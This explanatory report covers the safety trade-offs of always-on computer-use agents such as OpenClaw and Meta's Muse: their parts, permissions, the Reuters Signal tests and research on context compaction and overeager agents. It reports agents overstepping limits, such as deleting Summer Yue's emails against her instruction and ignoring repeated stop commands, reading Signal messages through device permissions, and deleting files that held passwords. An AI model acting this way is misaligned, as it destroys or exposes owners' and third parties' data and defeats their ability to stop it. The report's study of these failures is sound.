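# The safety trade-offs of giving always-on AI agents broad access to a computer

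## What are always-on computer-use agents?

An always-on computer-use agent is an AI system that keeps running between requests and operates a computer on a person's behalf. It does this by reading the screen, clicking and typing, or by running commands. It can also start tasks by itself, on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new email. Its owner gives it access to files, messages and online accounts, and usually talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. The two best-known examples are OpenClaw and Muse. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that people install themselves. Muse is a consumer product that Meta launched in September 2026 and runs in its own cloud.

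The safety problem with these agents is hard to separate from their usefulness. An agent needs access to a mailbox to sort it, but with that access it may also delete or forward messages. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that the "fundamental tension" in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

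### The parts of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An always-on agent has a few more parts than this definition includes, and arguments about its safety mostly depend on what each part does.

An always-on computer-use agent is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text and images and produces text. A model cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out the actions it chooses. OpenClaw is a harness, and its users decide which company's model to connect. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek among the options. Meta supplies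 both the model and the harness for Muse.

A tool is a program the model can ask the harness to run, for example to write a file, search the web, query a calendar, send an email or execute a command. A skill is an add-on of instructions, and often code, that gives the agent a new ability. The skill only describes how to reach a goal, and the model picks the tool calls as it goes, so one skill can lead to different actions on different days. People tend to think of a skill as a fixed recipe, which Pirch and colleagues call a misconception. By May 2026, online marketplaces offered more than a million skills.

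The agent also needs credentials for the owner's accounts and for the model. An API key lets software call a model directly, and the provider measures and bills each use in tokens, units of text a few characters long. Some harnesses instead used a subscription login, the sign-in for a flat-rate consumer plan.

A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to store whatever should last. OpenClaw does this in plain text files, which *Agents Unleashed* lists: USER.md holds facts about the owner, IDENTITY.md describes the agent, SOUL.md sets rules for its behaviour, TOOLS.md covers its tools, and HEARTBEAT.md has instructions for when and how to connect with different applications. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files. They serve as persistent memory because the agent writes notes for itself in them and reads them in later sessions.

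The last part is the schedule, which wakes the agent whether or not the owner has asked for anything. First-time setup of OpenClaw creates a job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, unless the provider supplies another interval. The job waits until the agent is idle, runs in its main conversation and sends what it finds to the owner as a direct message. It doesn't run if the owner has left the checklist explicitly empty, but does if the checklist is missing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents an earlier version, which also defaulted to 30 minutes, or an hour for people who connected through an Anthropic login instead of an API key. Hermes Agent, a similar system, has the same kind of timer, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* gives its shortest interval as one minute.

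### One working cycle

Suppose the timer goes off at half past nine, while the owner is on a train and an email that moves a meeting is waiting in the inbox. In this case, the cycle that Pirch and colleagues traced in OpenClaw-style agents runs roughly as follows.

1. The harness sits in an endless loop and waits for an event. This can be a message from the owner, a signal from a web service or, as here, a timer. A component called the gateway filters what comes in, so that only approved senders can talk to the agent.
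2. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will see. Pirch and colleagues write the main part of it as a function, f(I, M, T, S, C), where I is the agent's identity, M the relevant memories, T the available tools, S the descriptions of installed skills and C the state of the current session. The event itself follows as the request.
3. The model reads the context and returns either an answer or a structured request to use a tool, for instance to list the unread mail.
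4. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and chooses again: open the email, check the calendar, move the appointment, draft a reply. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.
5. The harness sends the owner a closing message, and the agent saves what seems worth keeping to its memory files.

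The model can act on the computer only through the harness, which carries out its requests, so a firm limit has to be enforced in the harness or below it. A rule in SOUL.md is only text that the model reads, and Pirch and colleagues warn that later text can override it. The email's contents also enter the same context as the owner's instructions.

The full transcript contains every tool call and result, but what the owner sees on their phone depends on the messaging channel and the chosen level of detail. On the train, the owner may see only a single line about the new meeting time.

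A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness condenses the context when it reaches that limit. An error that remains in the agent's memory after condensing can affect what the agent does weeks later, after people have forgotten where it came from.

### How this differs from a chatbot or a supervised agent

A basic chatbot answers when someone writes to it, and a wrong answer has no effect outside the conversation unless a person acts on it. Wang and colleagues argue that OpenClaw is different because it combines tools, persistent memory and direct access to the operating system, which together can turn a sentence in ordinary language into a command that runs on the owner's machine.

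Agents that work through one task under supervision fall in between. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read files and run commands, sometimes for long stretches. But a programmer starts the job to get a particular result and can inspect that result before using it. Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study because the agents' tools and privileges are more tightly controlled.

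An always-on agent can start a task with nobody present. It stays connected to accounts after the task that needed them ends, and it carries notes from one job into the next. None of this requires a more capable model. A coding agent with a timer, a mailbox and a memory file has most of what makes an agent always-on, so the two are less distinct than their product names suggest.

### OpenClaw, Muse and their rivals

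Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. Among its earlier names was Clawdbot, which he changed to Moltbot after Anthropic complained that it infringed its trademark. He settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Two weeks later he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0, with faster installation and a redesigned interface, followed on 30 August.

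OpenClaw quickly drew attention on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Any GitHub user can bookmark a project with one click by giving it a star, so star counts are better evidence of attention than of how many people run the software. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars and 600 contributors on 15 February, less than three months after the first commit. Pirch and colleagues reported more than 360,000 stars in May. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reported about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, or copies of the code, by 26 August, so most of the rise came in the first half-year.

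Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and paid plans, for people with no technical experience. Within weeks, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The gap implies that up to about a million people a week used the agent without asking it for anything, perhaps by reading what it had sent them.

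On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). According to a Ukrainian news report on the same call (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*), about a quarter of them were using it daily, which would be around 2.5 million people. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's arrival in the European Union on 7 December.

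Other large companies are also moving toward such agents. Anthropic has Claude Cowork, which IBM counts among the new tools that bring agents to ordinary users. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw. OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator, and OpenClaw users can connect models from both OpenAI and Google. In China, Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw.

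There are also related open-source agents, which Pirch and colleagues group by their developers' main priority. IronClaw's developers put security first, while Nanobot's kept its code small. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a more restricted environment.

### Where the agent runs

The simplest place to run the harness is the user's main computer. This is convenient because the agent works alongside the user's own documents, browser and programs, but it also gives the agent access to a great deal. The agent stops when the computer goes to sleep.

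That last inconvenience is one reason enthusiasts bought a separate machine. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* describes a small craze for running the agent on a Mac mini, Apple's compact desktop computer. Some owners even bought a second one. Others can rent a computer in the cloud instead. Either way, the agent can't reach files on the user's main computer unless the user copies or shares them. But it can still reach any account signed in on the separate machine, such as email, just as it could on the main computer.

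Muse runs in the third kind of place, the provider's cloud. Each user gets a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and kept separate from other users' machines. Meta says this machine holds the agent and the person's data and stored credentials. The agent works through the services its owner connects and through a built-in browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that the owner can watch this browser. The agent keeps working after the owner closes the app. Users don't have to install or maintain anything, but the personal data the agent works with is stored on Meta's computers.

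The harness and the model can run in different places. An OpenClaw agent on a laptop typically sends its context, including whatever it has just read, to a model on a provider's servers. Keeping everything on the user's own hardware requires a local model, which Pirch and colleagues list as an option.

### What people use them for

Much of the appeal is that these agents handle small chores the owner would otherwise have to remember. Forrester describes early OpenClaw users whose agents brief them each morning, watch their inboxes and suggest replies, monitor calendars and websites, organise files and fill in web forms. Goldman also mentions concert tickets and restaurant reservations.

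Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes how its writer forwarded voice memos to his agent and asked for transcripts. The agent downloaded and installed transcription software, transcribed the memos and saved the text to a document on his desktop. He then had it keep a coding project running and send him spoken updates while he cooked. A chatbot could have told him which transcription program to install, but the agent could install it for him, only because he had let it put new software on his computer.

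Meta's own examples for Muse are more domestic, such as selling a car for more, lowering a bill, or turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. For the European launch, Meta suggested booking a ski weekend in the French Alps. These examples are advertisements, but the usage Zuckerberg described in October was similar. Shopping was popular, as was connecting the agent to email and calendars. Among engaged users who bought things through Muse, more than a quarter had an average purchase above 200 dollars, so at least some people trust it with larger purchases.

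None of these accounts measures how much time an agent saves after subtracting the time its owner spends setting it up, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. OpenClaw's maintainers describe different effects on people's lives. Josh Lehman, who has three small children, told GitHub that handing work to agents lets him get back to playing with them. Val Alexander had seen people so excited by what the agent could do that they gave up sleep to do more.

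A Forrester analyst nearly installed OpenClaw at home but could not find enough everyday uses to justify that level of access. The analyst immediately thought of dozens of uses at work, starting with a backlog of meeting requests before a conference, but those would have meant also giving the agent access to an employer's email and files.

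## Which permissions do these agents need, and what does each one expose?

The access that put off Forrester's analyst consists of many separate permissions. A permission, granted by the owner or by default, lets an agent read or change something. Some permissions cover a single service, such as one email account, while others cover a whole device, such as the right to capture whatever is on the screen. An agent's reach is everything it can actually read or change with its permissions, whether or not the owner intended it. Reach usually extends beyond the connected apps listed on a settings page, and it is a better guide to how much damage a mistake could do.

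These agents need broad permissions because they are meant to do many kinds of tasks. Muse needs to connect to its owner's email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps, SiliconANGLE reports. On a Mac, it can also work with files, messages, notes and mail in the owner's own programs, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Tsai's *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (2026). OpenClaw's users can give it access to almost anything. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* describes people using it to monitor health data, control devices at home and arrange purchases with car dealers, and adds that such work requires access to services such as data storage and banking apps.

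Whether an owner can undo what an agent did depends partly on whether the agent changed something or disclosed it. An owner with a backup can restore a deleted file. The backup doesn't help once the file's contents have gone to the wrong person or to another company's server, so a read-only permission is less safe than it sounds.

| Permission | Tasks that need it | What else it opens | Can the owner undo the effects? |
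|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen folders | Sorting downloads, editing a document | Everything else in those folders, such as tax returns and passport scans | Changes, with a backup |
| Full Disk Access (Mac) | Searching stored mail or text messages | Almost everything on the Mac, including other apps' data | Changes, with a backup |
| Shell commands | Installing software, converting files, running code | Most of what the user account can do, including sending files over the internet | Often not; deletion by command normally skips the Trash |
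| Screen capture | Using programs that offer no other connection | Anything on display, in any app | No, if the image has left the computer |
| Accessibility control | Clicking and typing in ordinary programs | Text and buttons in other apps' windows | Depends on what the agent clicked |
| Notifications | Alerting the owner to urgent messages | Message previews from other apps | No, if the agent has passed on the text |
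| Logged-in browser sessions | Booking, shopping, filling in forms | The whole account behind each login | Depends on the website |
| Email and calendar | Sorting mail, replying, moving meetings | Years of letters, receipts and password-reset links | Deleted mail, usually for some weeks; sent mail, no |
| Payment methods | Buying things, paying bills | Other purchases, up to the card's or account's limit | Card purchases sometimes, bank transfers seldom |
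| Installing skills | Adding abilities or connecting new services | Whatever the skill's code can do with the agent's other permissions | Removing the skill does not reverse what it did |

### Files and commands

On a Mac, an app needs the user's consent before it opens files in Documents, Downloads, the Desktop, iCloud Drive or a network volume, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. To give an app access to the whole storage device, called Full Disk Access, the user has to add it in System Settings. The folder permission mostly covers documents that people have put there themselves. Full Disk Access also covers data other apps have stored for their own use, including the Mail and Messages archives.

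An agent looking for an address in last year's text messages needs access to the message archive, but the permission that opens it also opens nearly everything else on the disk. A product can add a narrower setting of its own. Meta says Muse can read Apple's Messages only when the owner has turned on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector, according to IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), though a magazine columnist disputes that Muse kept to this. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, but the connector is part of Muse, so once the owner has granted Full Disk Access, Meta's software has to stop the agent from reading messages when the connector is off.

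Disk encryption, such as Apple's FileVault, keeps anyone without valid login credentials from reading the contents of a stolen Mac. It doesn't protect files from the agent, because the agent runs after the owner has logged in.

Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, and the right to run them is probably the most versatile permission an agent can hold. Scientific American's writer got his transcripts because his agent could install transcription software. This one permission replaces dozens of specialised tools, which also makes it very hard to list in advance everything it allows. With shell access, an agent that renames a folder of holiday photos could also upload them. Commands normally run with the rights of the account the agent uses, so an agent installed under the owner's everyday account can change most of what the owner can, except anything the operating system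 protects separately.

Some developers give the agent a list of approved commands, but IBM researchers found that an attacker could use approved commands to run forbidden ones (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*).

Muse has a shell too, but a bad command could damage only its cloud machine and the accounts connected to it, not the owner's laptop. Meta's staff were among the first to try this arrangement. Sheasha (2026) recalls in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that giving unattended software their inboxes, calendars and a shell "didn't always work out as planned".

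### Screens, accessibility and notifications

Many programs have no connection designed for agents, so an agent has to use them roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. The agent sees through screen capture, which isn't limited to the program it is using. A screenshot taken to find a button in a spreadsheet may also include a chat window beside it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent has to send the screenshot there before it can find the button.

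Accessibility control lets an agent click and type, and often gives it a second way to read what is on the screen. Operating systems offer it for people with disabilities, who may rely on software to read a window aloud or press a button for them. That software has to work in every program to be of much use, so the permission is broad, and an agent that receives it gets the same access. An agent with no connection to a mail account may still be able to open the mail program, click on a message and read it. Apple requires the user's permission for accessibility and for automation, in which one app controls another, partly so that apps can't use either to get around macOS's other protections.

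Signal, the non-profit messaging service, has objected to this use of accessibility settings. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, its president, Whittaker (2026), writes that the settings exist to help people and should not act as a "skeleton key" for AI agents. She names Muse as one of these agents and says users are encouraged to grant such deep permissions during setup.

An agent needs access to notifications to tell its owner that the school has called or a delivery is at the door. On Android, permission to read notifications normally covers every app that shows them. It can also let the agent dismiss a notification or press the buttons inside it, such as a quick reply. The agent sees only the part of a message that fits in the preview, and only from the time the owner grants access, but the preview of a short personal message is often the entire text.

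### Accounts, payments and skills

After a user logs in with a password, a website usually stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser. Until the cookie expires, the site treats whoever is using that browser as the account's owner, so an agent working in a logged-in session doesn't need the password.

Hiding passwords from an agent gives only limited protection. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can use stored credentials without seeing them, including passwords that the owner types into its browser. The agent can't leak a password it has never seen, but it can still do the wrong thing in an account the password opens. For instance, an agent that logs in to a shop to buy one item also gets access to old orders, delivery addresses and saved cards.

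Email connections can be narrower. Muse's owners choose whether it only reads their mail or can also send messages for them, and Axios reports that they can limit a permission to a particular task, service or transaction. Read-only access lets an owner get summaries and drafts without the risk that the agent sends a draft to the wrong person, but it doesn't narrow what the agent reads. Calendar access carries a similar social risk. An owner can quickly reverse a change the agent made to an appointment, but by then everyone invited may have received two notices.

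Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which creates a single-use card number and hides the owner's real card details. Meta says the agent checks with the owner before it buys anything or sends an email. Link also covers lost or damaged goods and guarantees returns on eligible purchases, so buying one of those by mistake is less of a problem than sending an unwanted payment to a person.

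According to Trend Micro, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sending an email and refuses high-risk operations such as bank transfers. OpenClaw did not enforce any approval step when Trend Micro examined it, so an owner could let it make financial transactions without confirming each one. Trend Micro sells security products and recommends them in the same article, but this comparison is about documented behaviour and doesn't depend on the company's view of the risks.

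The right to install skills differs from the other permissions because it lets the agent gain abilities after setup, so a list of what it can do on its first day may be out of date a week later. An owner who approves a skill for restaurant bookings also lets its code use permissions the agent already holds, unless the harness confines it. Some skills are malicious, but even one that isn't can do more than the owner expected. Sheasha says Muse can also write its own connectors for services that offer a suitable programming interface.

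### Why reach exceeds the list of connected apps

An agent can use what it learns through one permission to do more with another. Suppose it can read its owner's email and use a web browser. The owner asks it to cancel a gym membership but has never connected the gym account to the agent. The agent goes to the gym's website, clicks the "forgot password" link, opens the reset email and chooses a new password. Carrying out the request has given it access to an account that isn't on any list of connected apps.

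A second check at login would stop this on many sites. But if the code comes by text message, an agent that can read messages may be able to supply it. Recent versions of Android partly prevent this by hiding some login codes from apps that read notifications. The owner would have seen no warning about the gym account when granting either the email or the browser permission.

Two ordinary abilities, seeing private data and reaching the internet, can be enough for an agent to leak that data without being attacked. Microsoft reports that its staff asked an agent that investigated technical alerts to interpret a screenshot. The agent had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the screenshot. No customer suffered because the screenshot was a test image, but with a real one, the agent would have sent customer data to a company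 nobody had vetted.

The same agent came across a customer's secret credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its investigation report and saved it to its memory with a reminder not to use it. This left two more copies of the secret in places nobody would think to clean when the credential changed. An owner who disconnects the agent from a service stops it from fetching anything new, but the agent may keep what it has already written down.

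Permissions that cover a whole device can expose apps the owner chose not to connect. An owner may decide against connecting a messaging app but leave screen capture on because the agent needs it for a spreadsheet. The agent can then read any messages that appear on the screen. The app's developer can likewise refuse to offer agents a connection, but the operating system controls which programs may read the screen. In a post about an earlier Microsoft feature, Signal warned that agents with "pervasive permissions" could break the "blood-brain barrier between applications and operating systems".

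The same agent can therefore have different access on each of its owner's devices. Muse can access only its cloud machine and the services its owner has connected when it is used solely through a website. The Android and Mac apps can each add different device permissions.

### The Signal tests

A Meta employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal. Signal messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the devices in a conversation can decode them. The employee wrote in an internal post that she had definitely not given the agent access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had been surprised in the same way, and had then found that Muse had default permission to read push notifications on Android phones.

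Reuters published the exchange on 18 November in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). It had also tried to reproduce what the employee saw. Reuters described her post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to test Muse by asking it to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

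On an Android phone, Muse got the text of Signal messages from push notifications. On an Apple laptop, it read them by combining the accessibility and screenshot tools. Both times it used permissions from its initial setup and bypassed Connector, the Meta tool for linking apps to the agent. An owner who checked the linked apps would have had no reason to think that Muse could read Signal. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

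Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that Muse read Signal messages without breaking the app's encryption. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but the receiving phone has to decode it so a person can read it. Muse read the decoded text, which appears on the screen and perhaps in a notification, so better encryption would have made no difference.

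The iPhone result probably reflects how Apple builds its systems. iPhones and iPads keep each app in a sandbox, which separates it from other apps' data, whereas a Mac can give an app access to the full disk if the user agrees, according to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026). Mac apps from the App Store must also run in a sandbox. Meta's earlier AI app for the Mac, like those for ChatGPT and Claude, came from outside the store, and the blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, says these apps do too many things the sandbox would forbid. The iPhone's sandbox also limits useful features, since an agent that can't read other apps' messages can't remind its owner to answer them. Apple has since restricted the accessibility route on Macs.

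The testers explicitly asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show what the permissions allowed but not how often the agent reads private messages unasked. The evidence that it does so unasked is the employee's reminder and her colleague's similar experience. Bot Mutiny also cautions that the iPhone result applies to the testers' setup and may not hold for every device or later version.

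Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples in the Reuters report "isolated incidents". He said Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can enter other apps only through permissions they explicitly grant. Meta told Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, that Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app can request. On a Mac, the company said, the owner has to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta added that its employees have versions of Muse with some functions that aren't available to the public.

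That last point might explain some of what the employees saw. It explains the test results less well, since people at Signal and the AI Now Institute presumably didn't have Meta's internal version. The colleague's claim that notification access was on by default conflicts with Meta's statement that users must opt in, and the published accounts don't show which is right. He may have agreed to the access during setup and forgotten.

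Most of Meta's reply is compatible with what Reuters found, because the reply is about whether the owner gave permission and the tests were about how much that permission covered. Someone can knowingly give an agent access to notifications so that it can mention a delivery, without realising that this also lets it read Signal messages.

The employee's sister had not agreed to any of this. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *chatgpt gets all up in your imessages*, which discusses a similar ChatGPT plug-in, argues that this is partly an old problem of trust, because any contact could always have taken a screenshot and stored it with a cloud company. That is true, but a person takes a screenshot deliberately, while an always-on agent can copy messages without either person in the conversation noticing.

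### A landlord's email

Suppose a landlord emails a tenant a water bill for 84 dollars, due on Friday, and asks for a reply once it is paid. The tenant leaves this to an agent. The table below compares the access the task requires with the access the agent might well have if its owner has accepted the usual connections to email, files and a bank, though a cautious owner would grant less.

| Step | What the task strictly needs | What a typical grant gives |
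|---|---|---|
| Find the request | Reading one message | Reading the whole mailbox, old and new |
| Open the bill | Reading one attachment | Reading every attachment and, with Full Disk Access, almost every file on the Mac |
| Check the bill | The previous bill and the landlord's usual account number | All past correspondence and bank statements |
| Pay | One payment of 84 dollars to one known recipient | A bank login that can also pay other people and other amounts |
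| Reply | One message to the landlord | Sending any message to anyone in the tenant's name |
| Keep a record | A note that the bill is paid | A memory file that may also hold account numbers and other details from the mailbox |

The task doesn't need access to the tenant's calendar, health data or smart-home devices, and it doesn't need screen capture if the agent works through proper connections. An agent the tenant set up for other chores will often have some of these permissions anyway.

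Some of the excess access is easy to remove. If the agent can read mail but not send it, it can leave a draft for the tenant to check. Muse lets the owner choose this when connecting the account, and requiring approval before a reply is sent limits the agent further. Checking the bill is worth the extra reading, because a new account number could mean the message didn't come from the landlord.

Access to the mailbox is harder to limit, because a mail connection usually covers all of it and the agent has to look through messages to find the right one. The tenant could set up a filter that forwards the landlord's emails to a separate address and connect only that address. This would work well for one landlord, but if the agent is meant to handle whatever arrives, someone would have to write a filter for every sender who matters, and the agent would miss the first email from anyone new.

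Payment is the most awkward step. Link's single-use card suits an online checkout, but a landlord who wants a bank transfer may not be able to take a card. The agent would then need the tenant's bank login, which also gives access to the savings account and the list of past recipients. ChatGPT Agent would refuse to make the transfer. The bank might refuse too. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive has said it won't let agents act in customers' accounts. In many cases, it makes sense for the agent to check the bill and draft the reply, and for the tenant to make the payment. This takes the tenant a minute or two a month, and the agent no longer needs the permission that could lead to the largest financial loss.

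The agent can also have access for longer than it needs. The water bill comes once a month, but an OpenClaw agent on its default timer wakes 1,440 times in a 30-day month. If the connections stay open, it has access to the tenant's mailbox and bank account every time it wakes, but needs them for the bill perhaps twice.

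## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent with this much access can harm its owner even when nobody is attacking it. It may misread a request, lose track of a restriction, destroy something while doing a job, make up a fact, or send private information to the wrong place. The best-known case so far happened to someone who works on AI safety.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw on her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected her real inbox and asked the agent what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails without waiting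 for her approval.

Willison reproduced Yue's posts on 23 February, with a description of her screenshots, which show the agent running shell commands and reporting each one in the chat. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of moving everything in the inbox from before 15 February to the trash, unless it was on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what was going on. She told the agent to stop at 6:01, again at 6:02 and in capital letters at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to stop it.

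Later reports disagree about how much she lost. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number at more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts it in the hundreds. Samer writes in *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera* that the agent deleted everything during a live stream. The posts Willison reproduced give no number and mention no stream, and the command with the keep list targeted only older mail. Her account therefore supports only the claim that the agent deleted an unstated number of emails from her real inbox. Since the command moved mail to the trash, she could probably have restored much of it.

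The reports also differ on why her instruction failed. TechBriefly and the OECD both write that the agent ignored it. Yue says her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, in which a harness replaces a long context with a summary, and that this made the agent lose her original instruction. If so, the model no longer had her instruction in its context when it began to delete. This would also explain why weeks of testing hadn't exposed the problem, since a small inbox may never fill the context.

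Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. The harness may have held her new messages until the current run of commands finished, but her posts don't show whether it did.

### Instructions lost in a summary

Yue's diagnosis is plausible, because researchers have since reproduced the failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a neutral message such as "continue".

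The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary left out the rule against this in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary included the rule, the agent deleted emails in 2 (8%).

Repeating the rule immediately after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is still a lot given that the rule was in the user's latest message. One example suggests why the agent sometimes broke it. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the repeated rule conflicted with the summary.

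In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted similar rules in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The summarising methods they tried kept only 17% of the rules on average. For GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, the share ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. In one set of agent sessions, summaries kept about 90% of the rules when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew.

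A compaction summary is supposed to help the agent continue its task, and a prohibition can look irrelevant to that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Yet for models with the largest contexts, task scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction earlier. A developer who measures only whether the agent finishes its work could therefore miss the problem.

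The failure seems to come mainly from summaries that omit the restrictions, rather than from the length of the context. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared agents given the full context, a summary that kept the restrictions, and a summary that omitted them. The agents never crossed the forbidden boundary in the first two conditions, but did so in 87% of cases in the third. The problem therefore looks fixable in the harness. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the user's rules with a tool that copies them from the conversation and attaches them to every summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar remedy, called pinning.

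These fixes matter more for always-on agents than for short chatbot sessions, because an agent that runs for weeks may go through compaction many times. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that compaction is now routine in long-running agents and that developers often trigger it well before the context is full.

### Doing more than the owner asked

An agent can also overstep when it can still see the full request. People rarely list everything they want left alone, so the agent has to infer it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to a project. The fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of some working passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup. All three would have passed a test of task completion, because they had tidied the folder.

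The researchers built 500 such scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times with four coding agents and six models. A run counted as overeager if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, outside what the request authorised. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing. The model was the same in both, so the difference came from the software around it. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. However, answering its questions takes up the user's time.

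Clearer instructions also helped. On a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overstepped 3.9% of the time when the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, and 15.8% when it didn't. The size of this effect is uncertain. For another model, it shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios.

*SNARE* (2026) extended the work to 10,000 runs and found overeager behaviour on 19.51% of harmless tasks. Neither figure is the chance that something goes wrong in everyday use, because both teams selected scenarios that tempt an agent to overstep, and Qu and colleagues switched off the permission checks that would normally interrupt the agent. People who reviewed a sample of their results agreed with about three quarters of the violations the automatic judge had flagged.

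*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 desktop tasks with innocent instructions for agents that work through the screen. In 141 of them, carrying out the task causes the harm, for instance when the agent forwards a document containing confidential passwords to someone outside the organisation. Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in 40.4% of these tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 62.4%. Each model attempted each task three times, and the task counted as harmful if any attempt caused harm, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

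Ding and colleagues also found that the models showed caution mostly in the first few steps and seldom regained it later. When a second model divided up the task and gave Sonnet only the pieces, the rate rose from 62.4% to 92.2%, probably because no single piece looked dangerous.

Some of the damage is mundane. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long office and computing tasks, includes checks for side effects. One agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site as asked, but left a secret API key in one of the project's files. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

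*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) attributes some destructive actions to agents' failure to distinguish steps by how hard they are to undo. It describes agents that treat a "Confirm Delete" button just like a "Next" button. The problem is worse in a shell, where many deletion commands run without a confirmation window.

These studies don't all count the same thing. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), for example, leaves out general mistakes and counts only coordinated action towards a harmful result, so it would probably not count the full disk.

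Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 publicly posted reports of incidents from everyday use. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of the incidents as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and an incident could have both labels. Almost four in five caused no damage or a recoverable loss, while 3.4% were irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents fail, because people seldom post when nothing goes wrong.

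### The messages from Muse

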